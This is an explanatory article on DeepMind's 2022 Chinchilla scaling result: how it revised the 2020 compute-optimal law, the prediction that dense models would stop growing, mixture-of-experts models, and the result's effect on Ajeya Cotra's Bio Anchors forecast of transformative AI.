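# How AI Safety Forecasters Read the 2022 Chinchilla Scaling Result

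## What the 2022 paper found and what it corrected

The Chinchilla scaling result concerns how big to make a large language model, and how much text to train it on, when the amount of computing is fixed. Such a model is an AI system that generates text by predicting it piece by piece. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, reported in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* that the largest language models of the day were too big for the amount of text used to train them. With the same amount of computing, a smaller model trained on more text would have made better predictions. To test this, they trained such a model, Chinchilla, which outperformed a DeepMind model four times its size.

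People who forecast the arrival of advanced AI, many of them out of concern for its safety, also read the paper closely. Their forecasts depend on how much computation and data a more capable system would need, and the paper addressed both. Some concluded that progress would be slower, because text would run out or because training would take more computation than they had assumed. Others expected faster progress, because better models now needed less computation. One forecast the paper could affect was Bio Anchors, Ajeya Cotra's 2020 model of how much computation it would take to build AI with an impact comparable to the industrial revolution.

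### Parameters, tokens, loss and compute

A language model is a neural network, a very long calculation whose result depends on adjustable numbers called parameters. The number of parameters, N, is the model's size. The model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, averaging about three quarters of an English word. D is the number of tokens the model is trained on.

During training, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token at each position in a text, and the training program then adjusts the parameters slightly so that the token that actually came next would have had a higher probability. The loss measures how far off the predictions are, so a lower loss is better. It is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct token. At a loss of 2, the correct token typically gets a probability of about one in seven.

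Training compute, C, is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP, for floating-point operations) in the whole run. A simple approximation connects it to the other two quantities, and Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, explain where it comes from. To process one token, the computer uses each parameter in roughly one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2N operations. It then runs the calculation backwards to work out how each parameter should change, at about twice the cost, or 4N. The total is 6N operations per token, so

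C ≈ 6 × N × D.

The approximation leaves out some computation, such as the part that grows with the length of the passage the model processes at once. Hoffmann and colleagues compared it with a fuller count for models between 73 million and 6.8 billion parameters, and the two never differed by more than about 10%.

A laboratory usually knows its compute budget, C, beforehand, because it knows how many chips it has and for how long. With C fixed, doubling the number of parameters, N, halves the number of training tokens, D. With 10²¹ FLOP, a developer can train a model of 1 billion parameters on 167 billion tokens, or one of 10 billion parameters on 17 billion tokens. The small model may lack the capacity to use all that text, while the large one stops training long before it has learned what it could. The split with the lowest loss, which researchers call compute-optimal, is somewhere in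 between. Since a laboratory can typically do only one run at full scale, it has to extrapolate that split from much smaller runs using a scaling law, a fitted formula that predicts loss from parameters, tokens or compute.

### The 2020 law and the models that followed it

Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, published the first influential law of this kind. They trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens and fitted power laws to the results. As compute (C) increased, the best model size grew in proportion to C^0.73 and the best number of tokens in proportion to C^0.27. With ten times the compute, the best model would have about 5 times the parameters and train on about 2 times the tokens. They wrote that "big models may be more important than big data." Larger models reached a given loss with less text, so it seemed best to train a very large model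 and stop well before it had finished improving.

Hoffmann and colleagues replaced this law with one in which both exponents are close to 0.5. With ten times the compute, a model should then have about 3.16 times as many parameters (the square root of ten) and be trained on about 3.16 times as many tokens. The gap between the two laws widens quickly as compute grows. With a thousand times the compute, the model should be about 155 times as large and trained on 6.5 times as much text under the 2020 law, while both should grow by a factor of about 32 under the 2022 law.

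The large models of 2020 to 2022 seem to have been designed using the earlier scaling law. The sizes and token counts below come from Hoffmann and colleagues, and the last two columns are calculated from those figures.

| Model | Developer | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Compute (6ND) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA | Google | 137 billion | 168 billion | 1.2 | 1.4 × 10²³ |
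| GPT-3 | OpenAI | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | 3.2 × 10²³ |
| Jurassic-1 | AI21 Labs | 178 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 | 3.2 × 10²³ |
| Gopher | DeepMind | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 | 5.0 × 10²³ |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | Microsoft and Nvidia | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 | 8.6 × 10²³ |
| Chinchilla | DeepMind | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 5.9 × 10²³ |

GPT-3, Gopher and Megatron-Turing NLG differ in size by up to a factor of three, yet all three were trained on roughly 300 billion tokens. Developers were favoring size over data even more than the 2020 law implied they should. Megatron-Turing NLG used about 2.7 times as much compute as GPT-3, which under that law called for some 30% more text, but its developers used 10% less.

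Kaplan and colleagues had also warned that their law could not hold indefinitely. With enough compute, it predicted a lower loss than was achievable with the slowly growing amount of text it prescribed. They estimated that this contradiction would appear at about 10⁴ petaflop/s-days, or 9 × 10²³ FLOP, and said the figure was uncertain by a factor of ten in either direction. Gopher and Megatron-Turing NLG had already been trained with roughly that much compute.

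### Measuring the best split again

Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on between 5 and 500 billion tokens. They then used three methods to estimate the compute-optimal split between model size and training tokens.

Their second method is the easiest to follow, and other laboratories have since taken it up widely. It compares models of different sizes that all cost the same to train:

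1. Fix a compute budget. The team chose nine, from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²¹ FLOP.
2. At each budget, train models of many sizes. The budget dictates how much text each one gets, since D = C/6N: a model twice as large gets half the tokens.
3. Plot the final loss against model size, with size on a logarithmic scale. The points form a valley, with models on the left that are too small and models on the right that had too little text. Fit a parabola and read off its lowest point, which is the best size for that budget.
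4. Plot the nine best sizes against the nine budgets, both on logarithmic scales, and draw a straight line through them. Its slope is the exponent. The team got 0.49 for parameters, which leaves 0.51 for tokens.
5. Extend the line to the budget of interest. Gopher's was about 190 times the largest budget in the experiment.

The fifth step is the riskiest, but the third is also flawed. Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* that the valley is not exactly a parabola, so the fit can be off even when the data contain no noise. They reanalysed the published runs behind Llama 3, a 405-billion-parameter model for which Meta had used this method, and estimated that Meta's fit put the best number of tokens about 60% too high. That error wasted only 6.5% of the training compute, because the floor of the valley is quite flat. Kaplan and colleagues had noticed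 this too. By their fit, a model between 0.6 and 2.2 times the best size needs at most 20% more compute to reach the same loss. Being in the right region therefore matters more than finding the precise optimum, and the question for Gopher was whether it lay well outside that region.

The first method uses the loss throughout each training run rather than only at the end. The team trained each model size four times, with the longest run 16 times as long as the shortest. At each of 1,500 levels of compute, they found the run with the lowest loss and noted its model size and token count. The exponents for parameters and tokens were both 0.50. For the third method, they fitted a single formula for the loss to all the final results and got exponents of 0.46 for parameters and 0.54 for tokens.

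The three analyses show that the result is not an artefact of one fitting method, although they used overlapping runs and so are not independent experiments. The team also repeated the equal-compute method on two other datasets. Ordinary web pages gave exponents of 0.50 and 0.50, and computer code gave 0.53 and 0.47. All of these results are far from 0.73 and 0.27.

The team also tested the 2020 law against the first of the new methods at small scale. For a compute budget of 10²¹ FLOP, the 2020 law predicts an optimal size of 4.68 billion parameters, while the new method predicts 2.86 billion. The team trained a model close to each size, and the smaller one ended with the lower loss.

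### The loss formula

The formula from the third method became the part of the paper that forecasters used most, because it assigns a number to each source of error:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

with E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

E is the loss that would remain for an ideal predictor. Text is partly unpredictable, since a sentence can continue in many reasonable ways, so neither a larger model nor more data can bring the loss below E. A/N^α is the penalty for a finite model, because even a perfectly trained network of N parameters falls short of the ideal. Doubling the parameters cuts this term by about 21%. B/D^β is the penalty for finite training, because the model has taken only a limited number of steps on a limited sample of text. Doubling the tokens cuts this term by about 18%.

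At a budget of 10²¹ FLOP, the formula predicts a lower loss for the smaller of the two models. The model with 2.80 billion parameters can be trained on 59.5 billion tokens. Its size penalty is 0.249 and its data penalty is 0.395, for a predicted loss of about 2.33. The model with 4.74 billion parameters can be trained on only 35.2 billion tokens. Its size penalty is 0.040 lower, at 0.209, but its data penalty is 0.063 higher, at 0.458, so its predicted loss is about 2.36.

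The best split follows from the same trade. One per cent more parameters costs as much compute as one per cent more tokens, so at the optimum both must reduce the loss by the same amount. This gives the condition

αA/N^α = βB/D^β.

Combined with C = 6ND, the loss formula implies that the best N grows as C^(β/(α+β)) and the best D as C^(α/(α+β)). If α and β were equal, both exponents would be one half. The unrounded fitted values give the third method's exponents, 0.46 for N and 0.54 for D.

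### Chinchilla against Gopher

The three methods put the best model size for Gopher's compute budget between 40 and 70 billion parameters. Hoffmann and colleagues chose the top of that range and trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. By the 6ND approximation, Chinchilla took about 17% more compute, but the two totals are equal within the variation between counting methods. DeepMind's own figures for Gopher range from 5.76 to 6.3 × 10²³ FLOP.

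The main comparison used MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions in 57 subjects. Chinchilla answered 67.5% correctly (67.6% in the paper's table of results), Gopher 60.0% and GPT-3 43.9%. Chinchilla did better than Gopher in 51 subjects and worse in four. The paper also compares Chinchilla's score with forecasts that Jacob Steinhardt had reported in 2021. On average, 73 experienced forecasters had expected the best MMLU score to be 57.1% in June 2022 and 63.4% in June 2023. Chinchilla passed the June 2023 forecast fifteen months early.

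Chinchilla also did better than Gopher on BIG-bench, another broad collection of tests. Across 62 of its tasks, Chinchilla averaged 65.1% to Gopher's 54.4%, and it did worse on only four. It also had a lower loss on every part of the Pile, a large public collection of text. Hoffmann and colleagues put less weight on the Pile comparison because Chinchilla was trained on over four times as much text as Gopher, so its training data was more likely to include the test passages.

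The comparison was not perfectly controlled, because Chinchilla also used a newer optimizer (the procedure that turns errors into parameter changes), a slightly different way of cutting text into tokens, and more precise storage of its parameters during training. In a side experiment with 680-million-parameter models, the team found that the changes to optimizer and storage clearly lowered the loss on their own, so they probably account for some of Chinchilla's lead over Gopher. The comparison also included only two runs at this scale, with nothing in between. Still, if the 2020 law had been right, a model a quarter of Gopher's size would have done much worse than Gopher, and Chinchilla did better on almost every test. It also needed only about a quarter of the compute to run, since the compute used to produce a token is proportional to N.

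### Why the 2020 law came out differently

Hoffmann and colleagues explained the earlier error in terms of the learning rate, which sets how much the training program changes the parameters at each step. Developers usually raise it over a short warm-up and then lower it gradually until the end of the run. A run that stops while the learning rate is still high ends with a worse loss than it could have had.

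Kaplan and colleagues had used essentially one learning-rate schedule for all their models, long enough for about 130 billion tokens. To see how a model did with less text, they read its loss partway through training. Hoffmann and colleagues argued that those readings were too high, because a run planned to end at that point would already have lowered its learning rate. Short training therefore looked worse than it was, which distorted the comparison between model size and amount of text. In Hoffmann and colleagues' tests, a schedule more than 25% too long clearly worsened results, so they matched the schedule to the length of every run. They also noted that most of their models had over 500 million parameters, while many of the 2020 models had fewer than 100 million.

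The learning-rate explanation became standard, but the 2022 paper had shown only that a mismatched schedule raises the loss, not that it changes the best split. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues tested whether it does in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024). They reproduced the 2020 set-up, obtained a similarly steep law, and then made changes one after another over more than 900 training runs. The figures below are for one of their two datasets.

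| Set-up | Exponent for parameters |
|---|---|
| Reproduction of the 2020 experiment | 0.835 |
| Counting the compute of the output layer | 0.706 |
| Shorter warm-up for smaller models | 0.602 |
| Learning-rate decay matched to each run | 0.571 |
| Batch size, learning rate and optimizer tuned for each size, with no decay | 0.497 |

(The starting value should be compared with 0.88, the raw result in the 2020 paper. The familiar 0.73 includes a correction for batch size, the amount of text the program processes between two adjustments.)

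Matching the learning-rate decay to the length of each run moved the exponent by only 0.03, and the final set-up reached 0.497 with no decay at all. Porian and colleagues explain that, at the budgets of the 2020 experiment, it was never best to train on more than 10 billion tokens. By that point, a schedule built for 130 billion tokens has lowered the learning rate by less than 1.5%, so practically every relevant run had the same disadvantage of a learning rate that had barely decayed.

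The larger errors mainly affected small models. Kaplan and colleagues left the output layer, which turns the network's internal state into token probabilities, out of their count. That layer held 94% of the relevant parameters in the replication's smallest model and 8% in its largest. The warm-up was also fixed at about 1.6 billion tokens, more than the smallest models should have been trained on in total, so they needed extra text just to finish it. As a result, the amount of text hardly had to rise as compute budgets grew, and nearly all the added compute seemed to belong in larger models.

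In *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, Pearce and Song (2024) took the 2022 loss formula as true and calculated what an experimenter would have found using models as small as those of 2020 and leaving embedding parameters (the tables that translate between tokens and numbers) out of the count. With the original constants, they got an exponent of 0.74. So the 2020 measurements and the 2022 law are roughly compatible, and the mistake was extending a slope from tiny models to huge ones. However, the two replications also used small models, with at most 901 million parameters in the larger replication. They explain the old exponent well, but at Gopher's scale the main evidence in the original work is still the Chinchilla model.

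### Twenty tokens per parameter

If parameters and tokens should grow at the same rate, their ratio stays the same at every budget, and it only remains to measure it. The first method gives these compute-optimal amounts:

| Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| 400 million | 8.0 billion | 20 |
| 1 billion | 20.2 billion | 20 |
| 10 billion | 205 billion | 21 |
| 67 billion | 1.5 trillion | 22 |
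| 175 billion | 3.7 trillion | 21 |
| 1 trillion | 21.2 trillion | 21 |

The resulting rule of thumb is D ≈ 20N, or about 20 training tokens per parameter. Substituting this into C = 6ND gives C ≈ 120N², so the best model size for a compute budget C is N ≈ √(C/120). For Gopher's 5.76 × 10²³ FLOP, this comes to 69 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, almost exactly the same as Chinchilla's.

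The rule of 20 tokens per parameter is a good working approximation, but the second digit means little. For a 67-billion-parameter model, the equal-compute method gives about 25 tokens per parameter and the third method gives about 61. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) later traced this mismatch to mistakes in fitting and rounding the constants. Hoffmann and colleagues also saw signs that the best model size grows a little more slowly at high compute budgets than a straight line implies, in which case the largest models would need somewhat more than 20 tokens per parameter.

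The rule only minimizes training loss for a fixed training budget, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses. It ignores the cost of running the model afterwards, so developers who expect heavy use often train on far more than 20 tokens per parameter to get a smaller model. Czech and colleagues describe this as normal for small and medium-sized models, while the largest models in a family often stay near the compute-optimal ratio.

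The models that already existed in 2022 had been trained on far less data than was compute-optimal for their size. A model of GPT-3's size needed 3.7 trillion tokens, about twelve times what OpenAI had used. A compute-optimal model with a trillion parameters would have needed 21 trillion tokens and about 220 times the compute used to train Gopher.

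## The prediction that models would stop getting larger

A trillion-parameter model that needed 220 times Gopher's compute seemed likely to stay out of reach for some time. One early commentator on the DeepMind paper, writing in spring 2022 for readers interested in AI safety, went further and predicted that no language model larger than existing ones would appear for at least a few years. That would have been a sharp break from the trend. OpenAI's models had grown from 117 million parameters to 175 billion in the two years between GPT-1 and GPT-3, and Megatron-Turing NLG had since reached 530 billion.

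### The compute needed for each size

The prediction is based on a table in which Hoffmann and colleagues use the first of their three methods to estimate the compute-optimal budget for models of different sizes.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Multiple of Gopher's compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 67 billion | 1.5 trillion | 5.76 × 10²³ | 1 |
| 175 billion | 3.7 trillion | 3.85 × 10²⁴ | 6.7 |
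| 280 billion | 5.9 trillion | 9.90 × 10²⁴ | 17.2 |
| 520 billion | 11.0 trillion | 3.43 × 10²⁵ | 59.5 |
| 1 trillion | 21.2 trillion | 1.27 × 10²⁶ | 221.3 |
| 10 trillion | 216.2 trillion | 1.30 × 10²⁸ | 22,515.9 |

The trillion-parameter row is easy to check. At 20 tokens per parameter, such a model trains on 20 trillion tokens, so C = 6 × 10¹² × (2 × 10¹³) = 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, or 208 times Gopher's compute. The table's multiple is slightly higher because its token count is slightly higher. The square law, C ≈ 120N², gives a similar multiple of about 225, since a trillion parameters is about 15 times 67 billion.

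The other methods give different multiples. Under the third, the best size for Gopher's budget is 40 billion parameters and grows as C^0.46, so a trillion-parameter model would be optimal only at roughly a thousand times Gopher's compute. The commentator also noted that the trillion-parameter figure might be too low, because the paper showed signs that the best model size grows more slowly at high budgets.

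To get a forecast from the table, the commentator had to estimate how fast budgets would grow. He or she predicted that the largest models had already appeared, unless new chips made compute ten times cheaper and a company such as Google also decided to spend ten times as much on a language model. Together, these changes would provide 100 times Gopher's compute, enough to train a compute-optimal model of about 670 billion parameters. The commentator also assumed that developers would follow the 2022 law and that the models would be dense, meaning they use all their parameters for every token.

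The commentator also expected an engineering benefit, and thought gathering more good text would be far easier than efficiently splitting the computation for ever larger models across thousands of machines. If a model fits on a small group of chips, developers can give each group its own copy and a different portion of the text, then combine the corrections. A larger model has to be divided among chips that must keep exchanging intermediate results.

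### PaLM and the models designed after the paper

Google announced a larger model, PaLM, on 4 April 2022, six days after DeepMind released its paper. Narang and Chowdhery (2022), in *Pathways Language Model (PaLM)*, describe a dense model with 540 billion parameters, about 2% more than Megatron-Turing NLG. *Google Pathways Language Model*, an article on the language-industry news site Slator, gives the size of PaLM's training text as 780 billion "language segments", or tokens. PaLM therefore had 1.4 tokens per parameter and used about 4.4 times Gopher's compute. By the table, a model of its size should use more than 60 times as much as Gopher, so a much smaller model would have made better use of the compute.

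PaLM contradicts the prediction as worded, but is weak evidence about the reasoning behind it, because Google must have designed and trained PaLM before the DeepMind paper came out. Narang and Chowdhery report that PaLM beat earlier large models, including Chinchilla, on 28 of 29 language tasks. An undertrained model can still beat a compute-optimal one if it is trained with several times the compute.

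Splitting a very large model across chips was difficult, but PaLM shows that engineers were getting better at it. Google trained it on 6,144 chips and used 57.8% of their theoretical speed, which Narang and Chowdhery call the highest figure yet for language models at that scale. Smaller models could still require large clusters, because the number of chips depends mostly on total compute and the time allowed. According to an analysis of leaked data cited in *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, a 2025 article in the AI news publication Transformer, OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 chips for 90 to 100 days. The commentator was right that a smaller model needs less dividing up, but as budgets grew, engineers still had to coordinate thousands of machines.

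Models designed after the paper are a better test, but their developers often kept the sizes secret. *Frontier language models have become much smaller* (Erdil, 2024), written for the research organisation Epoch AI, put GPT-4 at 1.8 trillion parameters. That figure circulated as a rumour, and OpenAI has not confirmed it. If it is right, a model more than three times PaLM's size was released in March 2023, within a year of the prediction.

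After GPT-4, however, Erdil found that the leading models had become much smaller. If the growth between GPT-3 and GPT-4 had continued, they would have had close to 10 trillion parameters by the end of 2024, but he estimated that the best ones had 400 billion or fewer.

| Model | Year | Parameters | Basis for the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM | 2022 | 540 billion | Disclosed |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 1.8 trillion | Rumour |
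| Llama 3.1 405B | 2024 | 405 billion | Disclosed |
| Mistral Large 2 | 2024 | 123 billion | Disclosed |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2024 | 70 billion | Disclosed |
| GPT-4o | 2024 | about 200 billion | Erdil's estimate |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2024 | about 400 billion | Erdil's guess |

The estimates for closed models are based on speed and price. OpenAI served GPT-4o at 100 to 150 tokens per second and charged $10 per million output tokens, compared with $60 for the original GPT-4. Erdil modelled how fast and how cheaply a company could run GPT-4, and scaled-down versions of it, on the chips then available. He concluded that GPT-4o was probably about an eighth of GPT-4's size, but warned that the result could easily be off by a factor of two. The estimate also depends on GPT-4's size, which is unconfirmed. The open models provide firmer support for the trend, because anyone can verify their sizes.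 Mistral Large 2 and Llama 3.3 70B both did better on benchmarks overall than the original GPT-4.

Erdil names the switch from the 2020 law to the 2022 law as one cause of the shrinkage, but he calls it a one-time effect. Models should then grow again as compute rises. Under C = 120N², a dense model with GPT-4's estimated compute should have about 420 billion parameters, six times as many as Chinchilla. So the 2022 law cannot explain why models kept shrinking while compute rose.

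Erdil attributes this mainly to the surge in demand after ChatGPT. To save on running costs, developers began to overtrain smaller models, giving them more text than is compute-optimal. They also used distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. Meta's Llama 3 70B is a clear example of overtraining. It has the same number of parameters as Llama 2 70B, but was trained on 15 trillion tokens, over 200 per parameter, using 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Under the 2022 law, the compute-optimal size for that budget is about 230 billion parameters.

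### When the compute arrived

Within about three years, training budgets were large enough for a trillion-parameter model to be compute-optimal, but not a 10-trillion-parameter one. Epoch AI estimates the compute used in large training runs and gives each estimate a confidence label. The last two columns below are calculated from those estimates, again using C = 120N² for the compute-optimal size.

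| Model | Released | Compute (FLOP) | Confidence | Multiple of Gopher's compute | Compute-optimal dense size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | Low | 36 | 420 billion |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | High | 66 | 560 billion |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 6.4 × 10²⁵ | Low | 111 | 730 billion |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | High | 799 | 2.0 trillion |
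| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | Speculative | 260 | 1.1 trillion |

Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B with enough compute to make a 520-billion-parameter model worthwhile, but chose a smaller model and trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens, or 39 per parameter. The first training run with enough compute to make a trillion parameters worthwhile was xAI's Grok 3, which Epoch AI lists as the first model in its data above 10²⁶ FLOP. The DeepMind table puts that threshold at 1.27 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and Epoch AI's estimate of Grok 3's compute would have to be 3.6 times too high for the model to fall short of it. The estimate doesn't cover how many parameters xAI used.

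It was therefore reasonable to guess that a compute-optimal dense model of a trillion parameters would not become affordable for "at least a few years." The guess also fits the longer trend. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and at that rate a 221-fold increase takes 3.4 years.

Growth then became less regular. GPT-5, released in summer 2025, used less compute for its initial training on text than GPT-4.5, according to Epoch estimates reported by Transformer. Transformer's article attributes the pause partly to a shortage of chips. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch, estimated that a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would occupy at least 200,000 of the roughly 500,000 chips OpenAI had at the start of 2025. Companies had also found that further training in reasoning brought comparable gains for much less money.

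### Total and active parameters

Up to this point, one number has stood for a model's size. In a mixture of experts there are two. Parts of each layer exist in many versions, called experts, and a small component called a router picks one or a few of them for each token. The model's total parameters include all the experts, while its active parameters are only those that take part in processing a given token. Training compute depends on the active ones, so the approximation becomes

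C ≈ 6 × N(active) × D.

A developer can thus add experts, and total parameters, with little effect on the compute per token. Such models already existed in 2022. Hoffmann and colleagues mention Google's Switch Transformer, with 1.7 trillion parameters, and GLaM, with 1.2 trillion, but included only dense models in their table. The prediction makes sense only if it is also limited to dense models, because Switch Transformer and GLaM had already passed a trillion total parameters.

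The rule of 20 tokens per parameter also needs adjusting. Ludziejewski, Pióro and colleagues (2025), in *Joint MoE Scaling Laws*, trained over 280 models and fitted a version of the 2022 loss formula that includes the number of experts, with one expert chosen for each token. Their law gives these compute-optimal settings:

| Compute (FLOP) | Experts | Active parameters | Tokens | Tokens per active parameter |
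|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ | 1 (dense) | 1.7 billion | 9.7 billion | 6 |
| 10²⁰ | 32 | 0.67 billion | 24.9 billion | 37 |
| 10²¹ | 1 (dense) | 5.7 billion | 29.3 billion | 5 |
| 10²¹ | 32 | 2.85 billion | 58.4 billion | 20 |
| 10²² | 1 (dense) | 18.8 billion | 88.6 billion | 5 |
| 10²² | 32 | 12.2 billion | 136.9 billion | 11 |

At every budget, adding experts shifts the optimum toward fewer active parameters and more text. The size of the shift for a leading model is uncertain. The shift shrinks from more than sixfold to less than threefold across the table, and the experiments stopped at 2.7 billion active parameters, so the figures for the larger budgets are extrapolations. The optimum for the dense models is also about 5 tokens per parameter instead of 20, so the ratios do not carry over directly to DeepMind's set-up.

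Abnar, Shah and colleagues at Apple (2025) found the same direction of change in *Parameters vs FLOPs*, where they varied the share of experts that stay inactive while holding compute fixed. As that share rose, the best model had more total parameters, fewer active ones and a lower loss. They explain that the extra parameters give the model more capacity to fit the data, while using less compute per token leaves compute for more text. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) reports the same pattern at five compute budgets. Sparsity may have a drawback, since Abnar and colleagues found that sparser models did worse on reading comprehension than denser models with the same training loss.

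The two counts differ widely in Kimi K2, an open model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2025. Moonshot reported about 1 trillion total parameters, 32 billion active ones and 15.5 trillion training tokens. Those figures give a training compute of 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or about 5 times Gopher's. A compute-optimal dense model with a trillion parameters would need 221 times Gopher's compute. By the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, Kimi K2 looks heavily overtrained at about 480 tokens per active parameter, but slightly undertrained at about 15 per total parameter. The rule was measured on dense models, in which the two counts are the same, so it is unclear which count to use for Kimi K2.

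Its successor, Kimi K3, whose parameters Moonshot published in July 2026, is larger still. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) describes it as having 2.8 trillion total parameters, of which 104 billion are active. Its router selects 16 of 896 experts for each token. Even training it on 50 trillion tokens would take only 54 times Gopher's compute, while a dense model with 2.8 trillion parameters would need over 1,600 times Gopher's compute at the compute-optimal ratio of tokens to parameters.

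The prediction failed for total parameters, since Kimi K3 has about five times as many as PaLM. It has held up much better as a claim about the parameters a model uses for each token. Llama 3.1 uses 405 billion and Kimi K3 uses 104 billion, both fewer than PaLM's 540 billion. GPT-4 would use about 260 billion if the rumours about its design are right. Closed models from 2025 onward could be exceptions. GPT-4.5 had enough estimated compute to justify 730 billion dense parameters, but OpenAI has not disclosed its size.

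## Why a cheaper way to train lengthened the Bio Anchors forecast

The commentator who expected models to stop growing started from training budgets and worked out how large a model they could pay for. In Bio Anchors, Ajeya Cotra instead started from a model comparable to the human brain and worked out when somebody could afford to train it. The 2022 law raises the amount of text that a model of any given size should be trained on. This makes a brain-sized model more expensive to train and Cotra's date later, even though developers could use the same law to get a better model for the same money.

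Cotra did most of the work on the report between May 2019 and July 2020 at Open Philanthropy, a foundation interested in reducing risks from AI. In AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), a podcast interview about the report, she used "transformative AI" to mean AI with an impact on the scale of the industrial revolution. To make this measurable, she defined it as AI that makes the world economy grow ten times as fast, doubling every two and a half years instead of every 25. Her model forecasts when training such software becomes affordable, but somebody would still have to build it, which could take longer.

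### From the size of a brain to a date

Cotra used several biological quantities, or anchors, as guesses at how much computation transformative AI would take. One of them was all the computation that animal brains have done over the course of evolution. The 2022 law matters for the anchors that treat the AI as a neural network comparable to a human brain. For these, the calculation has five steps:

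1. Estimate how much computation the brain does per second, and assume that a transformative model would need a similar amount to run. This fixes the model's size, N, because the cost of running a model grows with its parameters.
2. Use a scaling law to estimate how many training examples, D, a model of that size needs. Cotra assumed that D grows as N^0.8.
3. Estimate the effective horizon length, H, which is how long the model must act before it gets feedback on how well it did. Cotra measured this in subjective seconds, meaning seconds of the model's own working time. A language model gets feedback at every token, which she counted as about one second. If the model had to finish an hour-long task first, a single example would take 3,600 seconds.
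4. Multiply the three. Training compute is proportional to N × D × H.
5. Project when that much compute becomes affordable. This depends on how quickly compute gets cheaper, how quickly better algorithms reduce the amount needed, and how much a developer would be willing to spend.

Most of the inputs were ranges. For the shortest horizons, Cotra spread her estimate evenly on a logarithmic scale between 1 and 1,000 subjective seconds, with a midpoint of about 32. Her overall best guess for the horizon length was several hours. She thought a transformative model might have to learn new skills as efficiently as a person does, and that it could get this ability only by practising on many skills that each take a long time to master. She also gave an 80% chance that scaling up 2020 methods would work with a large but not astronomical amount of compute.

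Cotra estimated that a dollar bought about 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2020. DeepMind's table of compute-optimal models lists 1.3 × 10²⁸ FLOP for a 10-trillion-parameter model, which would have cost $130 billion at that price. This assumes plain text prediction, with a horizon of one second. With a horizon of 32 seconds, the cost would have been about $4 trillion.

### Raising the exponent from 0.8 to 1

If training data (D) grows as N^0.8, where N is the number of parameters, training compute grows as N × N^0.8, or N^1.8. Under the 2022 law, D grows in proportion to N, so compute grows as N². In March 2022, a participant in an online discussion of the DeepMind paper applied this difference to Bio Anchors. If transformative AI needs a model 100,000 times larger than current ones, compute has to rise by a factor of 10¹⁰ instead of 10⁹. The participant estimated that this tenfold increase would push the forecast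 date back by a few years, to the extent that one trusts the neural-network anchors.

The change would have been far greater if Cotra had used the compute-optimal split of the 2020 law. Under that law, the best number of tokens grows only as about N^0.37 (0.27 divided by 0.73), and replacing 0.37 with 1 would have raised the requirement by a factor of about 1,400 in the same example. Her exponent was closer to the roughly 0.75 implied by another finding by Kaplan and colleagues, that a model eight times larger needs about five times as much data to avoid overfitting (learning quirks of its training text that do not carry over to new text).

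A model 100,000 times the size of GPT-3 would also be larger than most estimates of the brain's size. People discussing Bio Anchors used figures between 10¹³ and 10¹⁵ parameters for a brain-sized model. The new exponent has less effect at these sizes, as the calculation below shows. The calculation starts from GPT-3 for both exponents and leaves the horizon unchanged.

| Parameters needed | Multiple of GPT-3's size | Compute multiple, exponent 0.8 | Compute multiple, exponent 1 | Increase |
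|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 57 | 1,450 | 3,270 | 2.2 times |
| 10¹⁴ | 571 | 92,000 | 327,000 | 3.6 times |
| 10¹⁵ | 5,714 | 5.8 million | 33 million | 5.6 times |
| 1.75 × 10¹⁶ | 100,000 | 1 billion | 10 billion | 10 times |

The table covers only the change in slope. GPT-3 was itself undertrained, so a forecaster who had calibrated the old exponent on its actual token count would need to raise the whole requirement by another factor of twelve.

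The length of the resulting delay depends on how fast affordable compute grows. In Bio Anchors, compute per dollar doubles about every two and a half years, and algorithmic efficiency improves at about the same rate. Together these give a fourfold gain every two and a half years, so a tenfold increase in the requirement takes a little over four years to make up. If spending also rises quickly, the delay is shorter. Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) puts the total growth that Cotra expected at about 3.6 times a year, at which rate a tenfold increase takes 1.8 years to make up. "A few years" was therefore about right for the largest model in the table, while a model of 10¹⁴ parameters would be delayed by one to just over two years.

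Another participant at first agreed that the paper lengthened the forecast, but then looked up what Cotra had assumed about the exponent. The participant concluded that the news mattered less than it had seemed, because Cotra's report used a broad distribution, with substantial weight on data growing in proportion to model size or faster. Someone who had considered exponents from 0.6 to 1.2, for example, would have estimated a compute multiple between 10⁸ and 10¹¹ in the 100,000-fold case. Learning that the exponent is 1 rules out the highest of those estimates as well as the low ones. The middle of the forecast still moves later, but by less than if Cotra had been certain of 0.8.

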